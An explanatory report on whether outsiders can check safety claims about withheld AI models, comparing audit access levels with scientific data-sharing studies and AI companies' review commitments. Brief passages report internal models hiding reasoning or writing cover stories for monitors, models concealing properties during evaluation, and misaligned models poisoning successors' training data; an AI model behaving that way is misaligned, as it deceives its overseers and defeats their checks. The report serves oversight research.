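# Can safety claims about withheld AI models be independently checked?

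## What a withheld model is and what it takes to check a claim about it

An AI model such as Claude, Gemini or GPT is essentially a very large file of numbers, called weights, which determine how the model responds to any input. Anyone who has the file can run the model, alter it and test it. A withheld model is one whose weights outsiders cannot obtain. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google withhold their strongest models. They also publish statements about how safe those models are in launch announcements, in "system cards" (the technical reports that accompany a release) and in risk reports, where they argue from evidence about how much danger their models pose. Customers, governments and the public mostly have to take these statements on trust. Whether an outsider can check them depends on what the company lets that outsider see, what the outsider tests and how, and whether anyone else learns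 the result.

### Three degrees of withholding

In the mildest form of withholding, a company keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access through an app or a programming interface (API), which customers use to send prompts and get answers. A stricter company gives this access only to users it chooses. In the strictest case, only the company's own staff and systems use the model.

A model can move between these degrees quickly, as Google's Gemini 4 Carbon did while its weights stayed closed. Google gave the model to a small group of cybersecurity defenders in late October 2026, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Gemini 4 Carbon tops AI rankings, and cyber defenders get it first*. Two weeks later it opened the model to paying developers, businesses and subscribers to a plan that starts at $100 a month, according to Keverenge (2026) in *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Carbon to AI Ultra subscribers*.

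Internal-only models are harder to count. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports, based on more than two dozen sources, that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that people inside are debating whether to reserve future top models for internal use. One such model, a research version of Claude, produced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that an Anthropic mathematician presented. Anthropic's unreleased Model 2 is another.

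*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) raises concerns about models used inside AI companies for AI research, generating training data, evaluating other models, safety research, and maintaining core infrastructure. A misaligned model in that position, meaning one that acts in ways its developers did not intend, could manipulate safety research or poison its successor's training data. Earlier authors counted a model as internally deployed only if nobody outside the company could use it. Charnock and colleagues drop that requirement because a model on public sale may also do critical work inside the company. Their broader definition seems right, and it matters for checking because someone who buys access to such a model can test the product without learning anything about what it does inside the company.

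### Four kinds of safety claim

Safety claims concern a model's abilities, its tendencies, the safeguards around it, or the company's own procedures. Google's launch of Carbon, as Constantin reported it, supplies examples of three:

- Ability, or what the model can do: Carbon scored 88.2% on SEC-bench Pro, a test of finding real software vulnerabilities. (The safety version of an ability claim usually runs the other way, that a model falls short of some dangerous level of skill, but it rests on the same sort of score.)
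- Tendency, or what the model does when nothing forces its hand: high-severity misalignment alerts in Google's internal coding environments fell by almost 80%.
- Safeguards, or how well protections hold: no attack in the security company Gray Swan's benchmark of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, succeeded against Carbon.
- Procedure, or what the company does: an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for a recent model to allow for more security.

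An outsider would need different things to check each of these claims. The vulnerability score comes from a test made outside Google, but Google ran it without guardrails, so a customer who gets the model with guardrails on would be testing something else. To check the 80% figure, someone would need Google's alert logs and its definition of "high-severity". Only schedules, messages and staff could confirm the pretraining delay, because it leaves no trace in the model that a prompt could bring out.

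### Levels of access

The usual vocabulary comes from software testing, through Casper, Kolt and colleagues' *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). With black-box access, an outsider sends prompts and reads answers. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that this is the least an auditor should have, because it provides concrete evidence about the specific system being audited. Casper and colleagues argue that it is not enough. A finite number of queries can find an input that triggers a failure, but it cannot show that no such input exists. If an evaluator tries one kind of prompt 1,000 times and sees no failure, they can conclude with 95% confidence only that the failure rate for that kind of prompt is below about 0.3%. At a million uses a day, that still allows some 3,000 failures, and the estimate doesn't cover kinds of prompts the evaluator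 didn't think to try.

Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's inner workings or some ability to change them. The evaluator might read the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering), see the probability it assigned to each possible next word, or fine-tune it (train it further on data the evaluator chooses). Probabilities let an evaluator estimate how likely a rare answer is without waiting for it to appear. Fine-tuning helps distinguish a model that cannot do something from one that only refuses to, because further training can remove the refusals. Casper and colleagues cite work in which training on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a language model's safety measures.

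Researchers disagree about what counts as grey-box access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, classify access to raw chain of thought as black-box and fine-tuning on custom data as grey-box. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, classify chain of thought as grey-box, and Casper and colleagues reserve fine-tuning for white-box. Here, grey-box covers both. An evaluation report is much more useful if it lists what the evaluator could do than if it says only "grey-box access".

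White-box access means access to a model's weights and its activations, the intermediate values the network computes as it processes an input. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a model panders to a user's politics. With prompts alone, the auditor can collect conversations and look for pandering. Access to activations also lets the auditor train a classifier to predict from them whether the user came across as conservative or liberal. If the classifier fails, the model has no information about the user's politics to pander to, which is far stronger evidence than a set of transcripts that show no pandering. Companies reasonably worry that white-box access could leak the weights. One answer is what the paper calls "de facto" white-box access, where the auditor can run any analysis on the model but cannot copy its parameters.

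None of this lets an outsider check the company's conduct, which requires access to documents, logs and staff. Casper and colleagues call this outside-the-box access. The sources Brundage and colleagues list include records of computing use, board minutes, approval emails and interviews with the people who run each process. Outsiders have seldom had such access. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) finds that third-party evaluations have largely tested models through external interfaces before deployment, and argues for giving evaluators access like an employee's.

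All of these depend on how much time evaluators have. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. Charnock and colleagues' paper on evaluator access reports that outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 had one week. In a week, an evaluator can run existing tests but will usually struggle to build new ones or rerun those that broke.

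### Rerunning, replicating, reviewing, auditing

People use "independently verified" for at least four activities, which support different conclusions. One is rerunning a test, which means giving the same questions to the same model and seeing whether the same score comes out. This catches mistakes and cherry-picked runs, but it cannot reveal that the test itself was poor. It also requires the company to keep that version of the model available after newer ones replace it. A second, more demanding activity is replicating a finding, in which other people look for the same effect with their own set-up, perhaps on a rebuilt or comparable model. A success suggests that the effect does not depend on one laboratory's choices. A failure is ambiguous, since a rebuilt model may differ from the original in a way that matters.

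Reviewing an argument means reading a company's case for safety, along with any evidence supplied with it, and judging whether the conclusion follows. The reviewer may never use the model. Auditing an organisation is the broadest of the four. Brundage and colleagues define an audit as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims.

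Brundage and colleagues also propose four levels of assurance for such audits. At the lowest level, the audit takes a few weeks to a few months and costs very roughly $300,000 to $600,000. The auditor has API access and some private information, but largely trusts what the company says. The auditor can then say, for example, "we found no evidence that the system reliably helps with novel cyberattacks". At the second level, the audit takes months and costs perhaps $1 million or more. The auditor reproduces a sample of the company's own evaluations and can confirm that the company followed its release procedure for a given model. Neither level is likely to catch deliberate deception by the company. The top two levels aim to catch it, but they were not yet feasible when Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026.

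### Four conditions for a check

Whichever activity it is, a check by an outsider settles a claim only if four conditions hold:

1. Access: an outsider got to see or use whatever the claim is about.
2. Identity: the thing tested was the thing claimed about.
3. A test that could fail: had the claim been false, the test had a fair chance of showing it.
4. Freedom to publish: the outsider could report the finding without the company's consent.

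The four work like links in a chain, and doing very well on three does not make up for missing the fourth.

A company's offer to show evidence to qualified reviewers means little until a reviewer has seen the evidence. Scientists who offer their data "on request" often fail to send it. The access also has to suit the claim. For example, unlimited prompting of a model cannot confirm a statement about who reviews changes to its training code.

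Readers of a test report are most likely to take for granted the condition of identity, that the model tested is the one the claim is about. Charnock and colleagues' paper on evaluator access points out that a model may change in the last weeks before release, so that the version evaluators received differs materially from the one customers get. For example, guardrails may be on in one version and off in the other. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors at the second of their audit levels develop statistical signatures of a model's behaviour to confirm that the audited model is the deployed one. The problem is greater for an internal-only model, because even a careful test of the public model is evidence about a different and probably weaker system.

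The requirement that a test could fail is hard to meet for some safety claims. In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) observe that a model which hides a property during evaluation produces the same record of behaviour as a model which never had it. Testing behaviour can therefore show that a model has an ability, because one success proves it, but cannot show that a model has no hidden objective. Seth and Sankarapu call assurance "fragile" when an independent party cannot reproduce the check, or when the evidence is the wrong kind to support the claim, though a fragile claim may still be true. They accept that behavioural tests are often adequate for narrower claims with moderate stakes, such as bounds on bias or robustness.

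Mills's sources say the most advanced internal models have sometimes hidden their reasoning or written a "cover story" for the people monitoring them, which weakens chain of thought as evidence. Access to activations may help. Seth and Sankarapu cite an experiment in which simple detectors applied to a model's activations caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. But they do not think such methods are mature enough to solve this problem, and independent evaluators rarely get the access needed to run them.

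A claim can also be too vague to test. An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that "could" slow its releases. An outsider with the right documents could confirm that the requirements exist, but no release schedule would contradict the claim that they "could" slow releases.

Brundage and colleagues report that companies grant private access mostly through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that companies can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the resulting assessments. Suppose a company commissions five assessments and may block any of them. If only a favourable one is published, readers can't tell whether the other four were favourable or damning. Companies have decent reasons to remove some details, such as instructions for defeating a safeguard. Brundage and colleagues accept redacted public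 versions, provided that boards and, in some cases, regulators get the full text. The publication condition fails when a company can decide alone which conclusions are released.

### What open weights make checkable

Open-weight release, in which a company publishes the parameters for anyone to download, is a useful comparison because it meets most of these conditions. Nobody needs permission to start or to publish. Everyone has the same file, so two groups can test the identical model years apart, and the company cannot quietly change or retire it. Researchers can use every technique that works on the model itself, from prompting to fine-tuning and studying activations. Open models also help researchers test withheld ones. Casper and colleagues note that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from researchers who developed them on an open model and then tried them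 on the closed ones.

Even open weights do not let an outsider check everything. An outsider with only the weights cannot examine the training data, the training methods, the source code or the company's internal evaluations. Nor can they see the filters and monitors that run on the company's servers, or what the company does in-house with the model or with a stronger, unpublished one. Open weights therefore help a lot in checking claims about ability, moderately in checking claims about tendency and about safeguards trained into the model, and hardly at all in checking claims about procedure. They also do not settle whether a model has a hidden objective, because even someone with full access cannot yet confidently determine a model's aims from its weights.

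Publishing a model's weights is also risky. An evaluator can fine-tune the model to find out what it can really do, but someone who wants a harmful ability can fine-tune it too, and the company cannot recall the weights once people have copied them. Companies would have this reason to withhold weights even if they had no commercial reasons for secrecy.

Three approaches aim to allow some checking without releasing the model. Structured access lets outsiders use a model, or see private evidence about it, under terms its owner sets. In escrowed evaluation, a third party or protected hardware holds the model, the test questions or both, so that neither side sees the other's secrets. In third-party replication, people who did not produce a result try to reproduce it on the same model, a rebuilt one or a comparable one. The first two depend on secure infrastructure, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus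 on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports a gap between what is technically possible for them and what anyone has put into use.

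## How often research data "available on request" is provided

Many journals require each paper to include a data availability statement, which tells readers where to find the data. These statements often say that the data are available on request, or on "reasonable request". Anyone who wants to check the result then has to email the authors, who may not reply. Since 2001, several groups of researchers have sent such requests and counted how often they received the data. There are too few AI companies for a similar count, so these studies are the best measured record of how often people keep a promise to supply evidence later.

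### What came back

The largest test, Gabelica, Bojčić and Puljak's *Many researchers were not compliant with their published data sharing statement* (2022), covered every January 2019 article from the open-access publisher BioMed Central. Of these articles, 3,416 had a data availability statement, and 42% of those offered the data on reasonable request. For all 1,792 articles whose statements suggested the data might be available on request, the researchers emailed the authors, sent one reminder, and signed non-disclosure or data transfer agreements when asked. Of the 1,792 requests, 1,461 went unanswered and 77 bounced. The other 254 authors (14%) replied, and fewer than half of them sent data.

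Accounts of this study differ on whether 122 or 123 authors provided their data. The abstract in a Croatian research repository gives 122. *Data sharing practices among authors of biomedical publications* (Gabelica, 2021), a doctoral thesis describing the same survey, gives 123, but its table of refusals covers 132 authors, which leaves 122. The usual percentage, 6.8%, also fits 122, since 123 would round to 6.9%. Either way, about one author in fifteen provided the data as promised.

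Authors in the most prestigious journals provided data much more often. Tedersoo, Küngas and colleagues (2021), in *Data sharing practices and data availability upon request differ across scientific disciplines*, examined 875 papers from *Nature* and *Science*, spread over nine disciplines and twenty years. For 310 papers, they could not find the critical data and asked the authors for it, sending two reminders and waiting 60 days. They obtained data for 39.4% of the requests, ranging from 27.9% to 56.1% by field. Authors declined 19.4% and ignored 41.3%. Authors who had offered data on request supplied it 42.3% of the time, compared with 38.3% for authors who had made no such offer, a difference that could easily be chance.

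*Estimating social bias in data sharing behaviours* (Acciai, Schneider and Nielsen, 2023) reports an experiment on whether responses to data requests depend on who asks. The team emailed 1,634 authors who had offered data on request in *PNAS* or a *Nature* group journal, posing as prospective PhD students with Chinese or Anglo-Saxon names at more or less prestigious universities. In total, 54% replied and 14% shared data or said they would. Among people who opened an email from a student at an American university, a Chinese name lowered the chance of a reply by 7 percentage points. The university's prestige had no clear effect. The results did not confirm the team's registered predictions about willingness to share, so the evidence of bias mostly concerns who gets a reply.

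In the clinical study *Data sharing statements* (2025), Archer, Barks and colleagues emailed 419 authors who had said their data were available on request. They asked only whether the authors were able and willing to share the data and roughly when, and did not ask them to prepare or send the data. Of the 137 who replied, 43 said they were able and willing to share, and another 49 said they would share if certain conditions were met. The abstract overstates this result when it reports that "only 31% ultimately provided access". The 43 did not provide any data, and they were 31% of those who replied but only 10% of everyone emailed.

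Müller, Ficco and colleagues (2026), in *A quantitative account of how limited information sharing undermines comprehensive literature syntheses*, asked brain-imaging researchers for unpublished group results or clarifications, which ought to be easier to provide than raw data on individual people. They made 377 requests between 2017 and 2023, some to researchers who had not promised to share anything. They received replies to 52% of the requests and useful information from 29%.

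The table sets these studies side by side. The last column divides deliveries by replies, which matters later for the comparison with companies.

| Study | Requests | Replied | Delivered | Delivered, of those who replied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gabelica and colleagues | 1,792 | 14% | 7% | 48% |
| Tedersoo and colleagues | 310 | 59% | 39% | 67% |
| Acciai and colleagues | 1,634 | 54% | 14% (sent or willing) | 26% |
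| Archer and colleagues | 419 | 33% | 10% (able or willing) | 31% |
| Müller and colleagues | 377 | 52% | 29% (any useful information) | 56% |

### What happens when a journal requires sharing

One remedy is to make sharing compulsory, as the PLoS journals did early on. They published papers only if the authors agreed to make their data freely available on reasonable request. Savage and Vickers (2009), in *Empirical Study of Data Sharing by Authors Publishing in PLoS Journals*, asked ten PLoS authors for raw data and received one dataset. Vickers then wrote to the four who had refused, as a member of a PLoS editorial board, and reminded them of the rule, but none agreed to share. One apologised and said he would not have published in PLoS had he known about the rule. Ten requests are too few to establish the rate of sharing (it could plausibly be anywhere between 2% and 40%), but they are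 enough to rule out general compliance.

The *British Medical Journal* has pushed data sharing harder than most journals. *Has open data arrived at the British Medical Journal (BMJ)?* (Rowhani-Farid and Barnett, 2016) examined a random sample of 157 of its research papers from 2009 to 2015. Fifty declared that their data were available. For 38 of these, the data had to be requested from the papers' authors, and Rowhani-Farid and Barnett's requests produced data for six. The other 12 pointed to public sources or application forms. Three had dead links, three led to pages that did not identify the dataset, five required an application, and one led to data that anyone could download. In total, Rowhani-Farid and Barnett obtained data for 7 of the 157 papers, or 4.5%. Among the papers that had declared data available, 5 of the 21 clinical trials, which the journal's mandate covered, shared data,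 compared with 2 of the 29 other papers. The mandate may well have helped, but about three quarters of those trials did not comply with it.

Researchers who published trials in surgical journals shared data even less often. For *Data Sharing and Reanalyses Among Randomized Clinical Trials Published in Surgical Journals*, Bergeat, Lombard and colleagues (2022) sought data from 130 trials, half published before the journals adopted a data sharing policy and half after. They got data for two trials in each half. Five teams that published after the policy offered data on request, but Bergeat and colleagues followed each team's stated procedure and could not reach any of them.

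*Prevalence and predictors of data and code sharing* (Hamilton, Hong and colleagues, 2023) pooled 105 studies of this kind, covering about 2.1 million medical articles. It estimates that 8% of articles published between 2016 and 2021 declared their data public and 2% had data a reader could get immediately. These estimates come from overlapping but different sets of studies, so their ratio doesn't give the exact share of declarations that were false. Declarations rose from about 4% of articles in 2014 to 9% in 2020, while actual availability showed no clear rise. Across 12 studies, private requests for data succeeded between 0% and 37% of the time. Where a journal required authors to share on request, the pooled success rate was 21%, with a margin of error from 4% to 47%. Hamilton and colleagues also had to request data from researchers who study data sharing, and obtained it for 20 of the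 44 studies that had not published everything needed.

Weak enforcement probably explains much of this. In *Promised Data Unavailable?*, Michèle Nuijten, a psychologist who studies reproducibility, describes a recent case involving a 2023 trial of mindfulness-based therapy in *JAMA Psychiatry*. The trial's authors made an unusually specific promise to put the data in a university repository, for any purpose, after a 12-month embargo. In 2025, Nuijten's group wanted to verify the trial's surprising result. The authors ignored their emails for months, so the group turned to the journal, which answered that "there is nothing the journal can do to mandate approval of your request". After nine months they still had no data. Nuijten points out that the journal, which requires authors to make a data-sharing statement, could at least have corrected this one to say that the data were not available.

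### Why the rates differ so much

Some of the spread between 7% and 39% comes from what each team counted. Gabelica and colleagues counted only datasets that arrived, while Acciai and colleagues also counted promises to send one. Many people who promise data don't send it. Four of the surgical teams, for example, agreed to share and never did. Even a dataset that arrives may not be usable. In an earlier survey of 619 anaesthesiology trials, Gabelica received 24 datasets, two of them as PDF files, which are hard to reanalyse. One of the BMJ datasets came without a key to its variables, so Rowhani-Farid and Barnett could not match it to the paper.

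Data sharing varies greatly by field, mostly because researchers in some fields routinely deposit data before anyone asks. Hamilton and colleagues estimate that 57% of medical articles with genetic sequence data shared it publicly, compared with 1% of those with clinical trial data. Tedersoo and colleagues found that refusals were most common in the social sciences, psychology and the humanities.

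Data from older papers are harder to get. Tedersoo and colleagues obtained data for 56% of requests about papers from 2010 to 2019 but only 29% for the decade before, and they estimate that availability on request falls by about 6% a year. Müller and colleagues found that the odds of getting useful information fell by about 11% with each year of a paper's age. Age cannot explain the low rate at BioMed Central, though, because those papers were only two years old when the emails went out.

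Müller and colleagues sent up to two reminders, which raised their reply rate only from 44% to 52%. Looking up a person's address seems to help more, since people were much less likely to answer at the address printed in the paper than at one the team had looked up. Knowing the author personally helped most, multiplying the odds of a reply by about eight, but it did not significantly raise the chance of getting the information.

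The rate also depends on how much effort the requester makes. Rowhani-Farid and Barnett did not fill in application forms. If every paper that required one had eventually provided its data, their rate would have doubled to 9.6%. Gabelica skipped such procedures in the anaesthesiology survey, after earlier requests had taken years, but completed them for the BioMed Central papers, where the rate was still only 7%.

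The effect of the promise's wording is less certain. In the studies that Hamilton and colleagues collected, authors who had offered data on request supplied it between 0% and 100% of the time, compared with between 0% and 30% for authors who had said nothing. However, several of these studies were tiny, and Tedersoo and colleagues found almost no difference. Researchers supplied data for only one of the 24 anaesthesiology trials that had a data sharing statement. Statements that data are unavailable do seem reliable, since nobody who made one sent any data in the two studies that tested this.

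Authors who offer data "on reasonable request" decide which requests are reasonable. One BMJ author refused a request because they did not consider the proposed check "a reasonable research question".

### The reasons people give

When Tedersoo and colleagues asked 65 authors why they had declined, 29% said they had no time to search for the data, 28% had lost it, and 23% cited privacy or legal concerns. In Gabelica's anaesthesiology survey, 62 authors replied but did not share their data. Eighteen refused without giving a reason, and 13 asked for details of the project and declined after receiving them. Twelve said the data were not theirs to give, another 12 cited participants' privacy, and one wanted to be a co-author in exchange. Several authors Savage and Vickers contacted thought sharing was too much work.

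Privacy is the most legitimate of these reasons, and it surely justifies withholding some datasets. But Müller and colleagues asked only for group results, which contain no individual medical records, and their requests succeeded no more often than other people's requests for raw data. Most of those who replied without helping said they no longer had the data or couldn't find it, passed the request to someone else, or promised to look later and never did. Müller and colleagues conclude that poor record-keeping and lack of time are bigger obstacles than the law.

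Of the 16 BMJ authors who replied to requests for data, eight raised requirements that their published statements had not mentioned, such as a contract with their institution, a detailed plan, possible payment, or a visit to the university to see the data. Archer and colleagues suggest that some authors say data are available without having the means to provide them because they fear that openly refusing would hurt their paper's chances of acceptance.

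All of these reasons come from people who answered. About the 1,461 BioMed Central authors who stayed silent, nobody knows anything.

### Repositories that handle the requests

Clinical researchers have set up managed repositories so that access to data would not depend on individual researchers answering emails. A researcher submits a proposal, someone reviews it against stated criteria, and successful applicants get the data under an agreement. Two well-known repositories are the Yale University Open Data Access project (YODA), where academic reviewers rather than the drug company decide, and Vivli, which many drug companies use.

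Vivli publishes a list of the requests that its contributors have denied, with the company's name, the proposal's title and the reason for refusal. The list as of April 2026 does not include dates or the total number of requests received or granted, so readers cannot use it to calculate an approval rate or a typical delay. The most common reason for refusal, with more than 70 entries, is that legal, contractual or consent provisions prevent further sharing. Another 40 requests fell outside the company's own sharing policy. In 25 cases the proposal competed with the company's publication plans, and in 15 the company saw a conflict of interest and a competitive risk. Only ten requests were denied because of a reasonable likelihood that someone could identify a patient.

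Some of the refused proposals sought to check results. Regeneron turned down a reanalysis of survival data from pivotal cancer trials as out of scope. Daiichi Sankyo turned down a project on the availability and reanalysis of trial data because of ongoing regulatory activities. The companies also judge the same proposal differently. One request for data on liver cancer trials faced legal or consent barriers at Roche and GSK and a re-identification risk at Boehringer Ingelheim, while Bayer had not collected the data requested.

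A company can still protect its interests under a repository of this type, but each request gets an answer, with a reason and the name of whoever gave it. Unlike an email that a scientist ignores, this leaves a record that outsiders can check for patterns.

### Does a refusal suggest that the result is weak?

In 2006 Jelte Wicherts, a Dutch psychologist, and his colleagues reported that 73% of the authors they had asked for data from 141 psychology papers did not share it, although every author had signed an agreement to do so. A follow-up, *Willingness to Share Research Data* (Wicherts, Bakker and Molenaar, 2011), checked 49 of the papers for errors by recalculating the p-value of each of their 1,148 statistical results from the other numbers printed beside it. A p-value measures how surprising a result would be if there were no real effect, and psychologists conventionally treat values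 below 0.05 as significant. The check found 49 inconsistencies, including ten in which a result reported as significant was not significant when recalculated. Those ten came from seven papers, all by authors who had not shared their data. Papers with shared data had about 56% fewer inconsistencies than comparable papers without.

The evidence also looked weaker in papers with withheld data. *Replication concerns in sports and exercise science* found that 16.7% of p-values in these papers were between 0.03 and 0.05, which only just counts as significant, compared with 9.1% in papers whose authors shared their data.

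Later tests have not supported the link between withholding data and making errors. Claesen, Vanpaemel and colleagues (2023), in *Data sharing upon request and statistical consistency errors in psychology*, report that three large studies in 2017 found no convincing connection, but those studies mostly compared papers with and without public data, which is different from refusing a request. Claesen and colleagues therefore repeated the original design on a larger set of papers whose authors had received requests for data. They also reran the analysis of the 2011 data in 32 variants to see whether it depended on particular statistical choices. Overall, they found no robust evidence that authors who withhold data make more reporting errors. Withheld data may still contain errors, since an error in the data need not cause an arithmetical error in the paper.

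Even if the suspicion is right, a reader would learn little from a refusal, as a small calculation shows. The numbers are invented, but the low delivery rates are in line with the studies above. Suppose that a reader gives a result a 0.80 chance of being sound, and that authors deliver data for 10% of sound results and 5% of unsound ones. The reader asks for the data and does not receive it.

- Sound and not delivered: 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72
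- Unsound and not delivered: 0.20 × 0.95 = 0.19
- Chance that the result is sound, given no data: 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.19) = 0.79

The reader's confidence has changed by one percentage point. Even if data from bad papers were never provided, that confidence would be 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.20), or 0.78, so it could not have changed much more. Nearly all requests fail, for good and bad papers alike, so a failed request is only weak evidence that a paper is bad.

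If researchers instead provided data for 90% of sound results and 45% of unsound ones, the ratio would still be two to one, but a refusal would lower the chance that a result is sound from 0.80 to 0.42. A norm of sharing therefore also makes a refusal a serious warning about the result.

### How far this carries over to AI companies

The argument for treating these rates as a rough guide to AI companies is that scientists and companies face similar incentives. A scientist can write "available on request", or a company can announce that qualified reviewers may see its evidence, with almost no effort. Keeping the promise takes more work, because someone has to find the records, clean them and answer questions about them. If a reviewer then finds a mistake, whoever made the promise looks worse than if they had said nothing. They also usually decide which requests are reasonable, and often nobody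 penalises them for refusing. In medicine, declarations that data are available have multiplied for years without any clear increase in what readers can get. Someone who knows only that an AI company has offered access should probably not assume that the company will provide it.

The argument against applying these rates to AI companies is that most of the failures were unanswered requests, many with mundane causes. Junior researchers change jobs, their email addresses stop working and their old files are lost. An AI company has permanent staff and lawyers, and every reason to keep records of a model it is still selling, so it could not easily blame staff turnover for a missed request. The share of people who provided data among those who replied may be a closer comparison. It ranges from 26% to 67% in the table above, but those figures probably overstate people's willingness to share, because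 those who mean to help are more likely to reply. Neither set of rates is a sensible forecast for a particular company, and quoting "7%" as the chance that an AI company will keep a promise would misuse the BioMed Central study.

Commercial secrecy makes refusal more likely at an AI company than in most of science. The commercial value of the data seems to matter more than commercial funding alone. In the anaesthesiology survey, data were provided for 4 of 80 commercially funded trials and 20 of 439 with non-profit funding, about 5% of each group. (The thesis reports a significant difference between the two groups, but these counts do not show one.) The Vivli refusals on grounds of competition, however, suggest that commercial value does matter. The evidence behind a safety claim often has commercial value, because training records and internal test results can show a rival how a company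 built its model.

Security is a further reason to withhold evidence, and it has no close counterpart in these studies. A trial team can remove names from patient records and keep most of their scientific value. An AI company that claims its safeguards withstand attack may hold detailed records of the attacks that worked. Removing the methods from those records would leave a reviewer little to check, but if they are left in, a leak could help someone cause harm. This risk is a good reason to control who sees the evidence and under what conditions, but a much weaker reason to withhold it from everyone.

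There are also far fewer people asking for access to withheld AI models than for research data. Gabelica and colleagues could write to 1,792 authors and calculate a rate, but only a handful of companies build the most capable models and few organisations have the skill to examine them. A company can therefore often choose its reviewers before anyone applies, and a refusal rate would miss every group it never invited. Each request is easier to track, however, and a company that turns down a well-known evaluator may have to explain itself to journalists and governments, unlike a researcher who ignores an emailed request for data.

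Finally, AI companies and their evaluators deal with each other repeatedly. A scientist who ignores a stranger's email will probably never hear from that person again, but a company that breaks its word to an evaluator this year may want that evaluator's good opinion next year. That should make replies more likely, as acquaintance did for Müller and colleagues, and it may make access more likely too. However, an evaluator that depends on a company's goodwill for future access to its models has a reason to soften its criticism or accept limits on what it publishes. Scientists who requested data from strangers didn't depend on their goodwill in this way and could report every refusal.

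## What AI companies promise outside reviewers and what they provide

Researchers have graded the wording of AI companies' promises, rated how much the companies publish, searched for public signs that they kept particular commitments, and traced what they did after outsiders reported problems. These methods are less direct than sending companies a standard set of access requests and counting the replies. Researchers have run similar tests on scientists who offered data on request, but no study has tested AI companies this way.

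### What the written promises oblige a company to do

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, AI companies agreed to publish safety frameworks, policies for how they will identify and limit catastrophic risks from their models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of these frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. The scores are low partly because those industries have had decades to develop their practices.

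One criterion is external audit. A company scores 0% if its framework doesn't mention external audits, 10% if it only acknowledges them, 50% if it makes a structured commitment with important gaps, and 90% if the commitment is comprehensive. Firm wording ("we will") scores higher than discretionary wording ("we may consider"). The table shows the scores for eight of the companies.

| Company | External audit score | What the company offers in its framework |
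|---|---|---|
| G42 | 90% | Annual external audits of compliance with the framework, plus outside expert advice on assessments |
| Anthropic | 75% | Third-party compliance reviews about once a year |
| OpenAI | 50% | Outside validation of security controls and stress tests of safeguards |
| Cohere | 25% | Outside attempts to break into its systems or make its models misbehave |
| Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI | 10% | Possible involvement of outside experts |
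| Microsoft | 10% | A remark about the value of learning from external review |

The gap between the top two companies is smaller than it looks. Anthropic limits its reviews to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer could confirm that staff wrote the required report on a model's abilities and sent it to the chief executive, but would not assess whether the report was right. G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, also promises audits of compliance. It probably leads in good part because it adds outside advice, but it promises to seek this only "as deemed appropriate", and Stelling and colleagues give the same clause just 25% under another criterion. They did the work at SaferAI, an organisation that helped G42 write its framework. Neither company promises a regular outside judgement of whether its models are safe.

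These scores measure what companies wrote, so a company with a detailed framework would score well even if it ignored that framework or hired an auditor without the necessary skill. A company with excellent private practices would score badly if its framework was terse. The scores also go out of date quickly. Anthropic's 75% applies to a May 2025 policy that the company replaced in February 2026.

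OpenAI's promise of outside testing has conditions that leave it committed to very little. In its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promises to work with third parties to evaluate its models independently "when available and feasible", and only if it decides that "a deployment warrants deeper testing". It does not commit to any level of access, any length of test or any right to publish. OpenAI would break this promise only if it decided that a release warranted deeper testing, an outside tester was available and the work was feasible, and it still did not have the testing done. Hardly anyone outside the company could tell if that happened.

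OpenAI promises even less in its later *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with Californian and European rules. OpenAI says there that it "may solicit and obtain input from external experts", which does not commit it to consulting any.

In the Seoul commitments, companies likewise agreed to consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate". At most, this obliges a company to think about outside evidence, because the company decides what is appropriate. Anthropic's promise of "approximately annual" reviews is narrow but better in this respect, because an outsider can ask whether the company has gone more than about a year without one.

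*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) argues for such reviews on the grounds that customers, governments and the public often cannot tell whether a company follows its framework. A review would help, provided someone publishes the result. All twelve companies score 0% for publication because none commits to letting outside evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression.

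### What companies provide in practice

Some companies do more than they promise. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, asked companies whether they had commissioned outside tests before releasing a model. OpenAI answered that it had worked with the American and British government institutes and three private evaluators on its o3 model. Its framework barely requires it to invite anyone. These evaluators could publish without approval if they ran their tests independently on the released model. Pre-release results were under a non-disclosure agreement or needed OpenAI's approval, and OpenAI had "the final say" on what went into its system card.

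xAI reported no outside testing. The Chinese company Zhipu ticked "yes", but explained that it "intend[ed]" to share its model with organisations it preferred not to name, so readers cannot ask those organisations whether the tests took place.

System cards mostly report companies' tests of their own models. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards and classifies 68% of them as internal. The same few outside evaluators appear in different companies' cards, and developers help fund some of these evaluators.

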